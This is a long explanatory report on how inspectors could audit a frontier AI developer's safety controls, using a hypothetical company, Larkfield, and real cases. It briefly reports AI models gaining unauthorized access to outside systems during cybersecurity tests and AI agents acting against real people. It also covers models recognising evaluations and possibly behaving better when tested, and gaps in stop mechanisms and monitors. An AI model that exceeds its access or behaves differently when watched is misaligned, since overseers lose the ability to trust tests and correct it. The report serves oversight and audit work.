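A company that wanted to give the second layer real independence could set up an internal audit function. Schuett made the case for one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), but warned that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the ability of individual auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a possible design by comparing options through reasoning and analogy with other industries, but no one has yet shown that the design works at an AI developer.

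Gomez and colleagues divide the scope of an audit into models, the systems around them, and governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and becomes outdated as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay current longer. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay current longest, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. For Larkfield, a governance audit would have to include at least the deployment software, because the head of safety's decision takes effect there.

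Auditors employed by the company know it and can examine secret material without taking it outside, though outsiders may suspect them of favoring their employer. Outsourcing is quick to set up and looks more independent, but the outside firm has to receive sensitive data, knows less about how the company works, and may hope to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a permanent in-house chief auditor brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

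High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits would catch more but would take safety staff away from safety work. After an incident, a company can add a quick review lasting six to eight weeks, though this gives only limited assurance. It can also use automated checks that run all the time, but these need expensive software and someone to verify that they work. The audit plan is easy to update, and Gomez and colleagues recommend revising it during the year.

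What auditors can establish depends on their access. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, and procedures and system documents let auditors judge how it designed its controls. To find out what staff actually do, auditors need interviews, incident records and walkthroughs. To check technical controls, they may also need logs or the model weights, whose theft could be catastrophic. Companies can limit the risk of theft with secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. If that is still too risky, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to give limited assurance and explain what access was missing.

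### The same rule for everyone, and the rule in force at the time

Named people can still make incompatible decisions if they work from different rules. Suppose Larkfield's research group calls a model "high risk" if it can help an amateur attack a hospital's network, but its product group uses the term only for models that can carry out the attack unaided. A model that could help an amateur but couldn't act alone would need the chief executive's approval in the research group and a team leader's in the product group. An auditor could find every approval in order and still be unable to say how many high-risk models Larkfield had released. Teams have to use the same categories, thresholds and route to approval, or the company has to write down where they differ and why.

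Inspectors also need to know which version of the procedures applied at the time of each release. Suppose Larkfield lowers its pass mark from 396 refusals to 392 at noon on 10 March. Releasing a model with 394 refusals at nine that morning broke the rule, although the same release would have been allowed that afternoon. An inspector who has only the current policy from Larkfield's website will find no deviation. The company therefore needs to keep every version, with a record of when it took effect, who approved it, what changed and why. The public version may not be enough, because the state laws allow 30 days for publishing a change, and the company could release a model under the new rule before the public learns of it.

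Exceptions need their own log. Each entry should identify the rule version, the case, the person who allowed the exception, the reason and the end date. Under Larkfield's rule, an exception lasts at most 30 days. If the chief executive renews one eleven times, Larkfield has in effect changed its policy, and an auditor should report it that way.

### Changes just before a release

A change in 2025 shows why the dates matter. On 15 April, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, and the next day it released the models o3 and o4-mini under it. The new version dropped persuasion from the risk categories the company tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its usage policies. Its earlier model o1 had a "medium" rating for persuasion and o3 had none, so nobody could use the ratings to tell whether that risk had grown.

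Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard called ASL-3. Under the new version, ASL-3 no longer covered theft of model weights by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic said it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution, since it had not established that the model required it. That explains why it adopted the standard early, but not why it narrowed the standard that week. A defender could add that theft by employees who work with the weights every day is among the hardest kinds to prevent, and that a company should not promise security it cannot provide.

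An auditor who compared either release with the framework then in force would not count the change itself as a deviation. The auditor can still report when the change was made, which pending release it affected, and whether that release would have met the old version. Companies could also decide that a loosened requirement doesn't apply to models already in testing, except through the exceptions log. Tighter requirements could apply at once. This rule would sometimes delay a sensible correction, but a chief executive who supports the correction can sign the exception and give the reason.

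### Signs of failure

A signature from someone who could not refuse looks the same as any other, so the inspector needs other evidence. The marketing department may have announced the launch date before the test finished, or the head of product may set the approver's bonus. A record with no refusals proves little, since the models may all have been good. The inspector can learn more by asking what happened the last time a score was 395. If the staff reran the test until it passed, the head of safety probably could not refuse.

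Vacant posts are easier to find. If Larkfield's head of safety left in March and approvals continued in April, the inspector should ask who gave them and whether the chief executive had named that person in advance. An empty post in the second line or in internal audit may leave no trace in the release records, but it may show up as risks that nobody has reviewed. Gomez and colleagues' sample risk register has a column for the date of the last assessment, and a blank there is a reason to ask whose job the assessment was.

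Conflicting registers are probably common. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for coordinating that work. If Larkfield's deployment log contains nine models and the safety team's register contains eight, the extra entry may be a duplicate or a model that nobody tested. The inspector should find out which before relying on either list, and ask who was responsible for noticing the difference.

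## Keeping records that an outsider can rely on

Larkfield's deployment log lists nine models, while the safety team's register lists eight. To find out whether anyone tested the ninth, an inspector needs records that staff made at the time and some reason to believe that nobody has altered them since, and a board meeting slide that reads "all releases passed" provides neither.

### What to keep for one release

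An inspector can reconstruct a release decision if Larkfield keeps these records of it:

| Record | What an inspector can conclude from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, with the training run that produced it | Which model the decision was about |
| Test settings: the requests, instructions, tools, filters and grading rules | Whether the test followed the rule, and how to repeat it |
| Raw outputs from every run, including abandoned ones | Whether the reported score is correct |
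| Test report, including drafts | What the head of safety knew, and whether anyone softened the findings |
| Objections and the replies to them | Whether Larkfield released the model despite an unresolved concern |
| Approval or refusal, with the name, time and rule version | Whether an authorized person decided in time, under the rule then in force |
| Deployed configuration | Whether users received what the safety team tested |
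| Later incidents | What the test missed, and whether the company responded |

Without the raw outputs, an inspector can only confirm that a reported score of 397 is higher than the pass mark of 396. The raw outputs let the inspector grade the answers again and find, for example, that five answers counted as refusals begin with an apology and then give the instructions anyway. In that case, the correct score is 392 and the model failed.

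Failed runs matter because a model's answers vary. Suppose each answer has an independent 1.5% chance of being harmful, so the model refuses about 394 requests in a typical run. The model would pass a single run about 28% of the time. If the team ran the test four times and kept only the best result, the model would pass about 74% of the time, and its record would look the same as the record of a model that passed on its first run.

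*Record-keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide to the logging rules in the EU's AI Act, suggests recording the model version with a unique identifier for each training run, so that a company can reconstruct how it made the model.

Objections are harder to record, because staff may raise them in conversation or not at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors read unredacted board and committee minutes to see whether any release went ahead despite a documented concern, and that they look for decisions the safety framework stopped or changed. Larkfield could add a field to its approval form in which each reviewer either enters an objection or signs that they have none. Auditors could then treat an empty field as a missing record, rather than having to guess what a reviewer's silence in an email thread meant.

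### How auditors rank evidence

Auditing standards contain no single ladder from the best evidence to the worst. PCAOB's *AS 1105* and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition of the IAASB's standard on evidence, instead make several separate comparisons. Both prefer independent sources to internal ones, evidence the auditor obtains directly to evidence obtained indirectly, and originals to copies. IAASA adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence, so that minutes from a meeting outweigh someone's later account of it. For an AI company, these comparisons suggest the following order, from strongest to weakest:

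1. Evidence that the inspector obtains directly. The inspector sends the 400 requests to the ninth model and counts the refusals.
2. Evidence straight from a knowledgeable outsider. A testing firm sends the inspector the results of its own work on the model.
3. Records that the company made at the time. The safety team's log has an entry from the afternoon of the test, and product staff cannot edit it.
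4. Summaries that the company wrote later. A report for the next quarter's board meeting lists the model as tested.
5. Statements by management. The head of safety tells the inspector that the team tests everything.

Which evidence is more reliable can depend on the question. If the inspector wants to know whether anyone tested the model in May, a log entry from May is better evidence than a test the inspector runs in December. Watching the safety team at work provides direct evidence, but both standards warn that it covers only that moment and that people may work differently when watched. An independent source may not understand the subject. The reliability of company records also depends on the controls over who can edit them.

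Management's statements mainly help auditors decide where to look. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors cannot conclude that a control is effective from staff's answers alone. IAASA, however, counts it as evidence when managers refuse to make a statement the auditor has requested, such as a signed confirmation that they have disclosed every release.

Evidence from outside sources may also reach the inspector through the company. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how a company received and handled electronic information from external sources. They must also test either whether the company modified the information or the controls that govern its handling. The same precaution makes sense for AI audits. If Larkfield forwards an outside firm's test report as a PDF, the inspector can ask the firm for its own copy and compare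 the two.

Auditors gain more assurance when different kinds of evidence agree, and have to do more work when they conflict, as Larkfield's two lists do.

These standards cover financial statements, so an AI auditor would apply them by analogy. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed a revision with stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, and it is taking comments until 15 December 2026. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so AI auditors will still have to work out how to verify a log of model tests.

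### Checking in both directions

An inspector who checks each of the eight entries in the safety team's register against the matching release can find false entries, such as a test report for a model that never existed, but will miss a ninth model that was released untested, because it has no entry. To find an untested model, the inspector has to start from the releases and look for the matching tests.

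Accountants make the same distinction between existence (the recorded transactions took place) and completeness (the accounts include all the transactions they should). IAASA gives the example of a company that may have understated its debts. Examining the recorded debts would not show what was left out, so the auditor looks at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. For the same reason, an inspector who plans to examine only a sample of releases has to choose it from all the releases that took place, not just those with records.

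To check that every event was recorded, an inspector needs a list of events that does not come from the people who might have left some out. AI companies produce several such lists in their ordinary work.

Deployment software can log each version that begins serving users, so an inspector looking for untested releases would naturally start with that log. The log will be incomplete if engineers can publish a model by another route, such as an emergency script. To check for gaps, the inspector can ask an engineer to publish a harmless dummy model by every known route and see which attempts appear in the log. The inspector can also compare the log with billing records, since companies often charge customers according to the model they use.

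Access logs show use inside the company. Larkfield's rule requires a test before anyone outside the training team uses a model. If sixty product engineers sent requests to the model on 3 May and the test took place on 9 May, Larkfield broke the rule, even if the public release on 12 May complied with it.

Records of computing use can expose a model that is missing from every other list. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the software that assigns work to the chips usually records each job. Suppose Larkfield's chips ran for 10 million chip-hours last year, and its registered training runs, experiments and customer services account for 8.8 million. The other 1.2 million may have gone to failed runs or to a model that nobody registered, and the inspector should ask which. Computing records are much less useful for finding a skipped test, because a test of 400 requests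 uses too little computing for its absence to show.

If Larkfield rents its chips, the supplier can confirm the total. A developer that owns its data centers has no such supplier, and its electricity bills give only a rough check.

### Detecting changes to the log

All these comparisons fail if someone has edited the logs. Larkfield's rule keeps product staff out of the safety log, but an administrator could probably change it, and an AI model could write a year of plausible entries in minutes. A hash chain can make such changes detectable, though it does not prevent them.

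A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and a changed file almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, the logging software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If *m*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ). Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

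In a toy version, you get each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new test score, and keeping the last three digits. The first calculation uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 31 × 0 + 398 = 398 | 398 |
| 2 | 394 | 31 × 398 + 394 = 12,732 | 732 |
| 3 | 397 | 31 × 732 + 397 = 23,089 | 089 |

The second model failed with a score of 394. Suppose an administrator later changes the score to 396, which is a pass. The second fingerprint should now be 734, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice that the stored 732 is wrong. But the administrator can also replace that fingerprint and recalculate the later ones. The third becomes 151, and the log is consistent again.

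An outside copy prevents this. If Larkfield sent the inspector the number 089 on the day of the third entry, the inspector can recalculate the chain, get 151, and conclude that someone has changed at least one of the first three entries. If the inspector also has the first fingerprint, 398, and it still matches, they can narrow the change to the second or third entry. Staff can still rewrite anything they have added since the last copy, so with monthly copies they would have up to a month to turn a failed test into a pass.

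The administrator could easily defeat the toy function by also changing the third score to 335, which would bring the last fingerprint back to 089. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find a second input with the same fingerprint. Such functions can become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older, once widely used function. A company that keeps records for ten years should be ready to fingerprint them again with a newer function before the old one becomes insecure.

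An unbroken chain can still contain false entries. If the safety team entered 398 when the true score was 390, the chain would only show that nobody had changed the 398 since. The chain also can't show that the log is complete. If nobody logged the ninth model, the chain would have no gap where that entry should have been. Larkfield could also keep two chains, send fingerprints from the more flattering one, and use the other for its real work.

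Web browsers rely on public logs of a related design to catch falsely issued website certificates. Those logs are useful partly because website owners can search them for certificates they never requested. But hardly anyone outside Larkfield could notice a missing safety test, so the inspector still has to compare the chain with deployment, access and computing records. Brundage and colleagues propose a highest grade of AI audit that would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but they do not think it is technically feasible yet.

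### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Fingerprints can also show whether users received the model that the safety team tested. Gomez and colleagues list this check among their examples of control tests. At Larkfield, the safety team would fingerprint the model weights file just before the test and enter the fingerprint in the log. The deployment software would take another when it loads the model for users. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. The evidence is stronger if the inspector takes the second fingerprint in person, on a live server they pick.

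This could also explain the ninth model. If its fingerprint matches the eighth's, Larkfield may have logged one model twice. The inspector would still need to check that both entries used the same settings.

Because Larkfield's rule also requires a new test when the instructions, tools or filters change, the software should fingerprint this configuration as well. If the weights match but the configuration does not, Larkfield has deployed a system its safety team never tested.

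A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Engineers often compress a model before deployment by storing its weights with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a completely different fingerprint, even if the model answers almost every request the same way. The fingerprint doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed. The simplest solution is to test the compressed version, since that is the one people will use.

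A match shows only that the right file is on the server, which might still answer some users with another model. To check this, the inspector can send some of the original requests through the public service, without identifying themselves, and compare the answers with the stored outputs. The wording will usually differ because models choose words partly at random, so the inspector has to compare refusal rates. Because Larkfield could replace the file the next day, the deployment software should repeat the file comparison each time it loads a model.

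### How long companies must keep records

The main rules with fixed periods are these:

| Rule | What the company must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation, quality management documents, decisions of notified bodies, declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs under the provider's control | 6 months, unless other law provides otherwise |
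| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Information about serious incidents | 5 years after the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| Illinois SB 315 | The full audit report | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passages removed from published documents | 5 years |

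The EU AI Act's retention periods apply to high-risk systems and have not begun. The National Law Review reports that the postponement the European Commission proposed in 2025 became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Article 18* now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Member states must decide how the documents will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt.

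If a company keeps documents for ten years but logs for only six months, an annual audit may come too late to examine some of the logs. Article 19 of the EU AI Act allows a provider to delete its logs after six months unless the system's purpose calls for longer. An inspector who arrives in January to examine the previous year might then find no logs from before July. IAASA's standard advises auditors either to ask the company to preserve the data or to do the work while the data still exists. An inspector therefore has to ask for the logs to be preserved early in the period under examination.

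It is also unclear what the logs should contain. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific items only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to decide what is relevant.

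*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging the usual items, such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, is not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of the law is debatable, because Article 12 refers to the functioning of the system and mentions the people around it only for biometrics. But the paper describes well what a governance auditor relying on such logs would miss. A log might show that a model flagged a job application and that an employee clicked "approve" two seconds later, but not whether the employee had the time or the authority to disagree.

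The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management. However, its ten-year retention period appears to cover only the descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. Companies may also wait to compile the material on decisions until the EU's AI Office requests it. An account of a release compiled two years later is weaker evidence than a record made on the day of the decision.

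The Illinois Act has a similar weakness. It sets retention periods for the audit report and for redacted passages, but Section 10 sets none for the test outputs and approvals behind them. If the company did not let its auditor keep copies and later deleted the originals, nobody could check the auditor's conclusion, even though the report itself would be kept for years.

### What record-keeping costs

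Old weights are cheap to store, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk drive. The greater problem is security, because every retained copy of the weights is another copy that someone could steal. Larkfield could keep only the fingerprint of an old model and delete the weights, but then no inspector could repeat the test. The raw outputs can be dangerous too, because an archive of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, with the answers they produced, would help anyone planning a new attack.

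Privacy mainly affects logs of real use. The 400 test requests need not contain anything about a real person, so Larkfield can easily keep them for ten years. Users' conversations may contain medical histories or company secrets, and in Europe people can ask a company to erase their personal data. But deleting every conversation quickly can destroy evidence. Gomez and colleagues give an invented but plausible audit finding in which a company had deleted the conversations behind an incident under its standard retention rule before anyone investigated. They recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days, which would preserve the evidence most likely to matter while the company deletes the rest.

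Hash chains can ease the conflict between privacy and proof. Larkfield can store a conversation in a separate file and put only the file's fingerprint in the chain. If it later deletes the file, an inspector can still verify the rest of the chain, though nobody can verify the deleted text. The software should add a long random number to each file before taking the fingerprint, so that Larkfield can give fingerprints to an outsider without revealing what they represent. Otherwise, an outsider with the fingerprint of a bare test score could calculate the fingerprints of all 401 possible scores and find the match.

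Some material will remain too sensitive to hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarize it for the auditors. A summary protects the material, but the auditors then have to trust whoever set up the system and chose what went into it.

Legal exposure probably discourages good records more than anything else does. If a model causes harm, a safety engineer's earlier written warning could become the main evidence in a lawsuit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, but people who sue over an injury under other laws may still obtain the company's files. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from freedom-of-information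 requests. This keeps journalists and competitors from getting those documents through such requests, but does not by itself keep the original warning out of court. Managers might therefore encourage staff to raise concerns by phone, or set messages to be deleted after a week.

Good records can also protect a company. Illinois, like California, excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A dated test report showing what managers knew at the time would be more convincing evidence of this than a manager's recollection two years later.

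An auditor can also count missing records against a company. If Larkfield's rule requires a log entry for every test, a missing entry is a deviation even if the team ran the test. This gives Larkfield a reason to keep the records its rules require, but not to record an argument over the phone that no rule covers. A company that expects trouble therefore has a reason to require few records. An auditor who assesses the design of the controls can report that the rules don't require anyone to record objections, whether or not anyone raised one.

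## Testing whether the controls work

Larkfield could keep complete, tamper-evident records of a release process that doesn't work. To find out whether the process works, an inspector tests each control's design separately from its operation.

The inspector checks the design of each control first, because there is little point in sampling a control that could never have worked. The inspector can list the ways a dangerous model might reach users and identify which control would stop each one. At Larkfield, the deployment software should block an engineer who tries to publish an untested model. But the 400 test requests are in English, so a model that answers harmful requests in Welsh would pass. The inspector can report this gap without reading any approval records.

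An inspector needs evidence from the whole audit period to test whether a control worked. How much depends on whether software or a person carries it out. Software that blocks untested models does the same thing every time until someone changes it, so a few trials and a full history of its changes may be enough for a year. People get tired, go on leave and face deadlines, so an inspector has to look at many of their decisions.

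### From questions to surprise tests

For example, Larkfield requires its head of safety to approve or refuse each change before anyone uses the changed model. An inspector can test this rule in several ways, roughly ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

Interviews take little time and are the best way to learn how staff understand the rule. If two engineers disagree about whether a new filter needs approval, the inspector has found a weakness in the control's design. Staff may also mention a workaround that appears in no document. But interviews are poor evidence of whether the control works in practice, because people tend to describe what they are supposed to do.

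Reading the documents lets the inspector look back over the whole year. An approval form with a name, a score and a time is decent evidence that somebody signed before the change went live, but much weaker evidence that the signer read the test report. Timestamps sometimes help, since a head of safety who approved forty changes in ten minutes can't have studied them.

An inspector who sits with the safety team during a test can see things that the forms leave out, such as whether the head of safety opens the results or just asks a colleague for the score. But seeing a test run well in June gives the inspector no evidence about how tests were run in March.

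In a walkthrough, the inspector follows one change from the engineer's first request to the model running on the servers, and asks the person at each step to show the screen or document they used. Walkthroughs are good at finding gaps between teams. For instance, the inspector might learn that engineers add a search tool after the safety team has finished its test, which neither team's records would reveal. Following a refused change as well as an approved one is useful, since staff may never have worked out what happens after a refusal. One case can show that a control exists and how it works, but almost nothing about how often people skip it.

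Re-performance means carrying out the control again and comparing the result with Larkfield's record. The signature shows that the head of safety accepted a score of 398, and an inspector can check that score by grading the answers again. Even if the score is correct, this does not show whether the head of safety would have refused a bad one.

An unannounced test can show whether a control works under realistic pressure. With the board chair's agreement, the inspector has an engineer take an approved model and undo part of its training to refuse harmful requests. A product manager then submits it as a routine change, with a launch planned for the next morning, and nobody on the safety team knows it is a test. If the team tests the model and the head of safety refuses the change despite the launch, the control has worked. If the head of safety approves it, somebody else has to stop the release,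 so the test needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the people being tested.

Staff may resent such tests, and after the first one they will suspect every odd request, so an inspector can't run many. A milder option is to announce the audit but keep the choice of cases secret until the morning it starts. Gomez and colleagues see a similar advantage in examining technical controls in live use instead of in a controlled setting, because this shows, for example, whether the logs capture the interactions that matter.

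The surprise test is the strongest procedure, but it covers the least time, a single night. An inspector who wants to reach a conclusion about the year needs both the test and the approval forms, which cover the whole year.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose Larkfield's register for the year lists 240 changes under the rewritten rule. Checking one thoroughly takes hours, so the inspector picks 59 at random and finds that each has a passing test and a valid approval from before the change went live. Some of the other 181 could still lack a test or an approval, but the inspector can use a short calculation to estimate an upper limit on how many.

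Let *p* be the share of changes that deviate from the rule. A change picked at random complies with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them all comply with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean sample has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases examined, all clean | 95% upper limit on the deviation rate |
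|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true rate were above the limit, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The limit is the highest rate the sample doesn't rule out, and the true rate may well be zero.

For Larkfield, 5% of 240 is 12 changes. The formula slightly overstates the limit here because it assumes an endless supply of entries, whereas the inspector has examined about a quarter of them without repeats. If exactly ten of the 240 changes were unapproved, the chance that all ten fell among the 181 unexamined changes would be 181/240 × 180/239 × ... × 172/231, or 5.6%. For eleven, it would be 4.2%. The sample therefore rules out eleven or more unapproved changes at the 95% level, so the exact limit is ten.

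These numbers hold only if the inspector draws the random sample. If Larkfield's staff suggest the cases, or replace one whose file they can't find, the calculation is invalid, so a missing file has to count as a deviation. A single deviation among the 59 raises the limit to about 7.8%, and the inspector would have to extend the sample to 93 cases, with no further deviation, to bring it back to 5%.

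The formula also counts every deviation equally. The ten unapproved changes that the sample allows could all be corrected typos, or one could have given a model access to the internet. An inspector should therefore also examine all of the riskiest changes, but keep them out of the calculation. Software can check all 240 entries for a signature and a date, so the inspector can use the sample for questions that take judgement, such as whether the test suited the change.

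### Changes missing from the register

The inspector now counts the changes in the deployment software's log and finds 252. Twelve were never entered in the register, so no sample drawn from it could have included them. If nobody approved any of the twelve, the known deviation rate is 12 in 252, or 4.8%. The sample result is also consistent with up to ten deviations among the registered changes, so the worst case is 22 in 252, or 8.7%.

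If the inspector had drawn the 59 cases from the deployment log, the sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of the twelve. Comparing the two lists finds all twelve with less work, so it makes sense to do that before sampling.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. On 30 July it described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) from tests in which they believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident.

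Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A method that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and these four may have been easier to find because the staff already knew about them.

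Random sampling would hardly help with the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag. An inspector who read 299 of them and found no incident could conclude only that the share with a missed incident was probably no more than 1%, which could still be 4.7 million transcripts. For events this rare, a better test would be to write a few hundred fake transcripts of break-ins in varied styles, slip them into the collection, and count how many the search catches.

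### Decisions that come up six times a year

Larkfield's 240 registered changes include six major releases. The inspector examines all six, so there is no sampling error. If each complied and the list is complete, the inspector can state that Larkfield followed its rule for every major release last year.

Most readers of the report will care more about the next release. If we treat the six clean cases as a sample of how Larkfield makes such decisions, the upper limit on how often it breaks its rule is 39%. A company that broke its rule for one major release in three would still have a clean year about 9% of the time. The calculation also assumes that next year will resemble last year, which it may not if a rival launches something first, the head of safety leaves, or the next model is far more capable.

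The details of the six decisions can be more informative than the count. If the head of safety held up one release for three weeks over the head of product's objections, that is better evidence about future decisions than five releases nobody wanted to stop. The inspector can also review the seventh release soon after it happens. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident.

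Some controls may have gone unused. If nobody asked the chief executive for an exception last year, the inspector can judge how the exception rule is designed but has no evidence of how it works in practice, and shouldn't report the rule as effective.

### Running the safety tests again

The safety team can follow the release rule and still record a wrong score. An inspector can check for this by rerunning some of the tests. A sensible sample would include some tests chosen at random plus the narrow passes, because a team that wanted to turn a failure into a pass would probably have recorded a score of 396 or 397.

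Even with the same model version and settings, the scores will rarely match, because a model's answers vary. Suppose the log records 398 refusals and the repeat gives 394, so that the first run has two harmful answers and the second has six. If nothing about the model or the test had changed, each of the eight would have been equally likely to fall in either run, and the recorded run would have had two or fewer about one time in seven. This difference is no evidence of a false record, but it does suggest that the model is close to the pass mark of 396 and that a single run isn't enough to tell which side it is on. If the repeat gave 385 refusals, there would be seventeen harmful answers in total, and the recorded run would have two or fewer of them by chance only about once in 850 times. The inspector should then look for a different model version, different settings or a false entry.

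Repeating the exact test can't show whether the model has learned the questions. If engineers trained it on the 400 requests, or on close copies of them, it may refuse all of those yet answer new ones. So the inspector needs to write fresh requests of the same kind and difficulty. To check that the two sets are similarly hard, the inspector can run both on another company's model, which should score about the same on each. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics, so that they do more than validate the approach the company has chosen.

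Some tests are dangerous to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. In early October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. An audit firm with fewer resources might do better to watch the developer's own staff repeat the most dangerous tests, even though this provides weaker evidence.

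### Timing a stop order

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". An inspector could check that figure with a stopwatch. The company repeated it on 18 November in its wider safety statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

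*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room stops a job. When a monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if not. A cache, or store of recent answers, delays the stop, presumably by letting a job keep using a permission briefly after Control Room withdraws it. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

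The inspector first has to decide when timing starts. OpenAI's text counts from the decision to stop a job, while 凤凰网 counts from when Control Room receives the order. If a manager decides to stop a job at noon and takes a minute to find the right command, the claim could be true by 凤凰网's definition and false by OpenAI's. Timing should end at the job's last output, which the inspector should measure independently of Control Room's log.

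One stop that takes 41 seconds would disprove the claim, but three stops of ten seconds each might just be luck, because the delay probably depends on how recently the job renewed its permission. If the inspector stopped 59 jobs at random moments and all of them halted in time, the same formula would put the share of slow stops at no more than about 5%. The inspector would be wise to add trials at busy times and on jobs that run many copies of a model at once.

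OpenAI also built the system to stop all model output if Control Room fails. A full test would require switching Control Room off and halting the company's frontier research, so an inspector would probably have to settle for a trial on an isolated part of the system. The inspector would also need to check which jobs Control Room covers. OpenAI describes it as connecting every research job that runs a model, but 凤凰网 reports that it covers all jobs involving frontier models and that the company is still adding others. The inspector can compare Control Room's list of jobs with the jobs running on the company's chips. OpenAI's public products run on a different system, so none of these tests would apply to them.

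Even a perfect result would cover only the last step of a longer process. If the monitors take forty minutes to detect that a model is misbehaving, cutting the stop from 35 seconds to five makes little difference. A program the model has already started on another machine may also keep running after the model's output ends. To time the whole process, the inspector could plant harmless but suspicious behavior in a research job, without telling the people who watch the alerts, and measure the time until everything stops. Independent evaluators who work inside the company would be well placed to do this. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes such an arrangement for testing developers' safety claims, and OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

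### Models that recognise tests

Staff work more carefully when an inspector is watching, and some AI models now behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that refuses 398 of 400 harmful requests in Larkfield's test may refuse fewer when the same requests come from real users. Running the test again wouldn't expose this, because the model could recognise the second test too.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings from the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which doesn't give the number of runs or explain how they were scored. The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then behaved any better.

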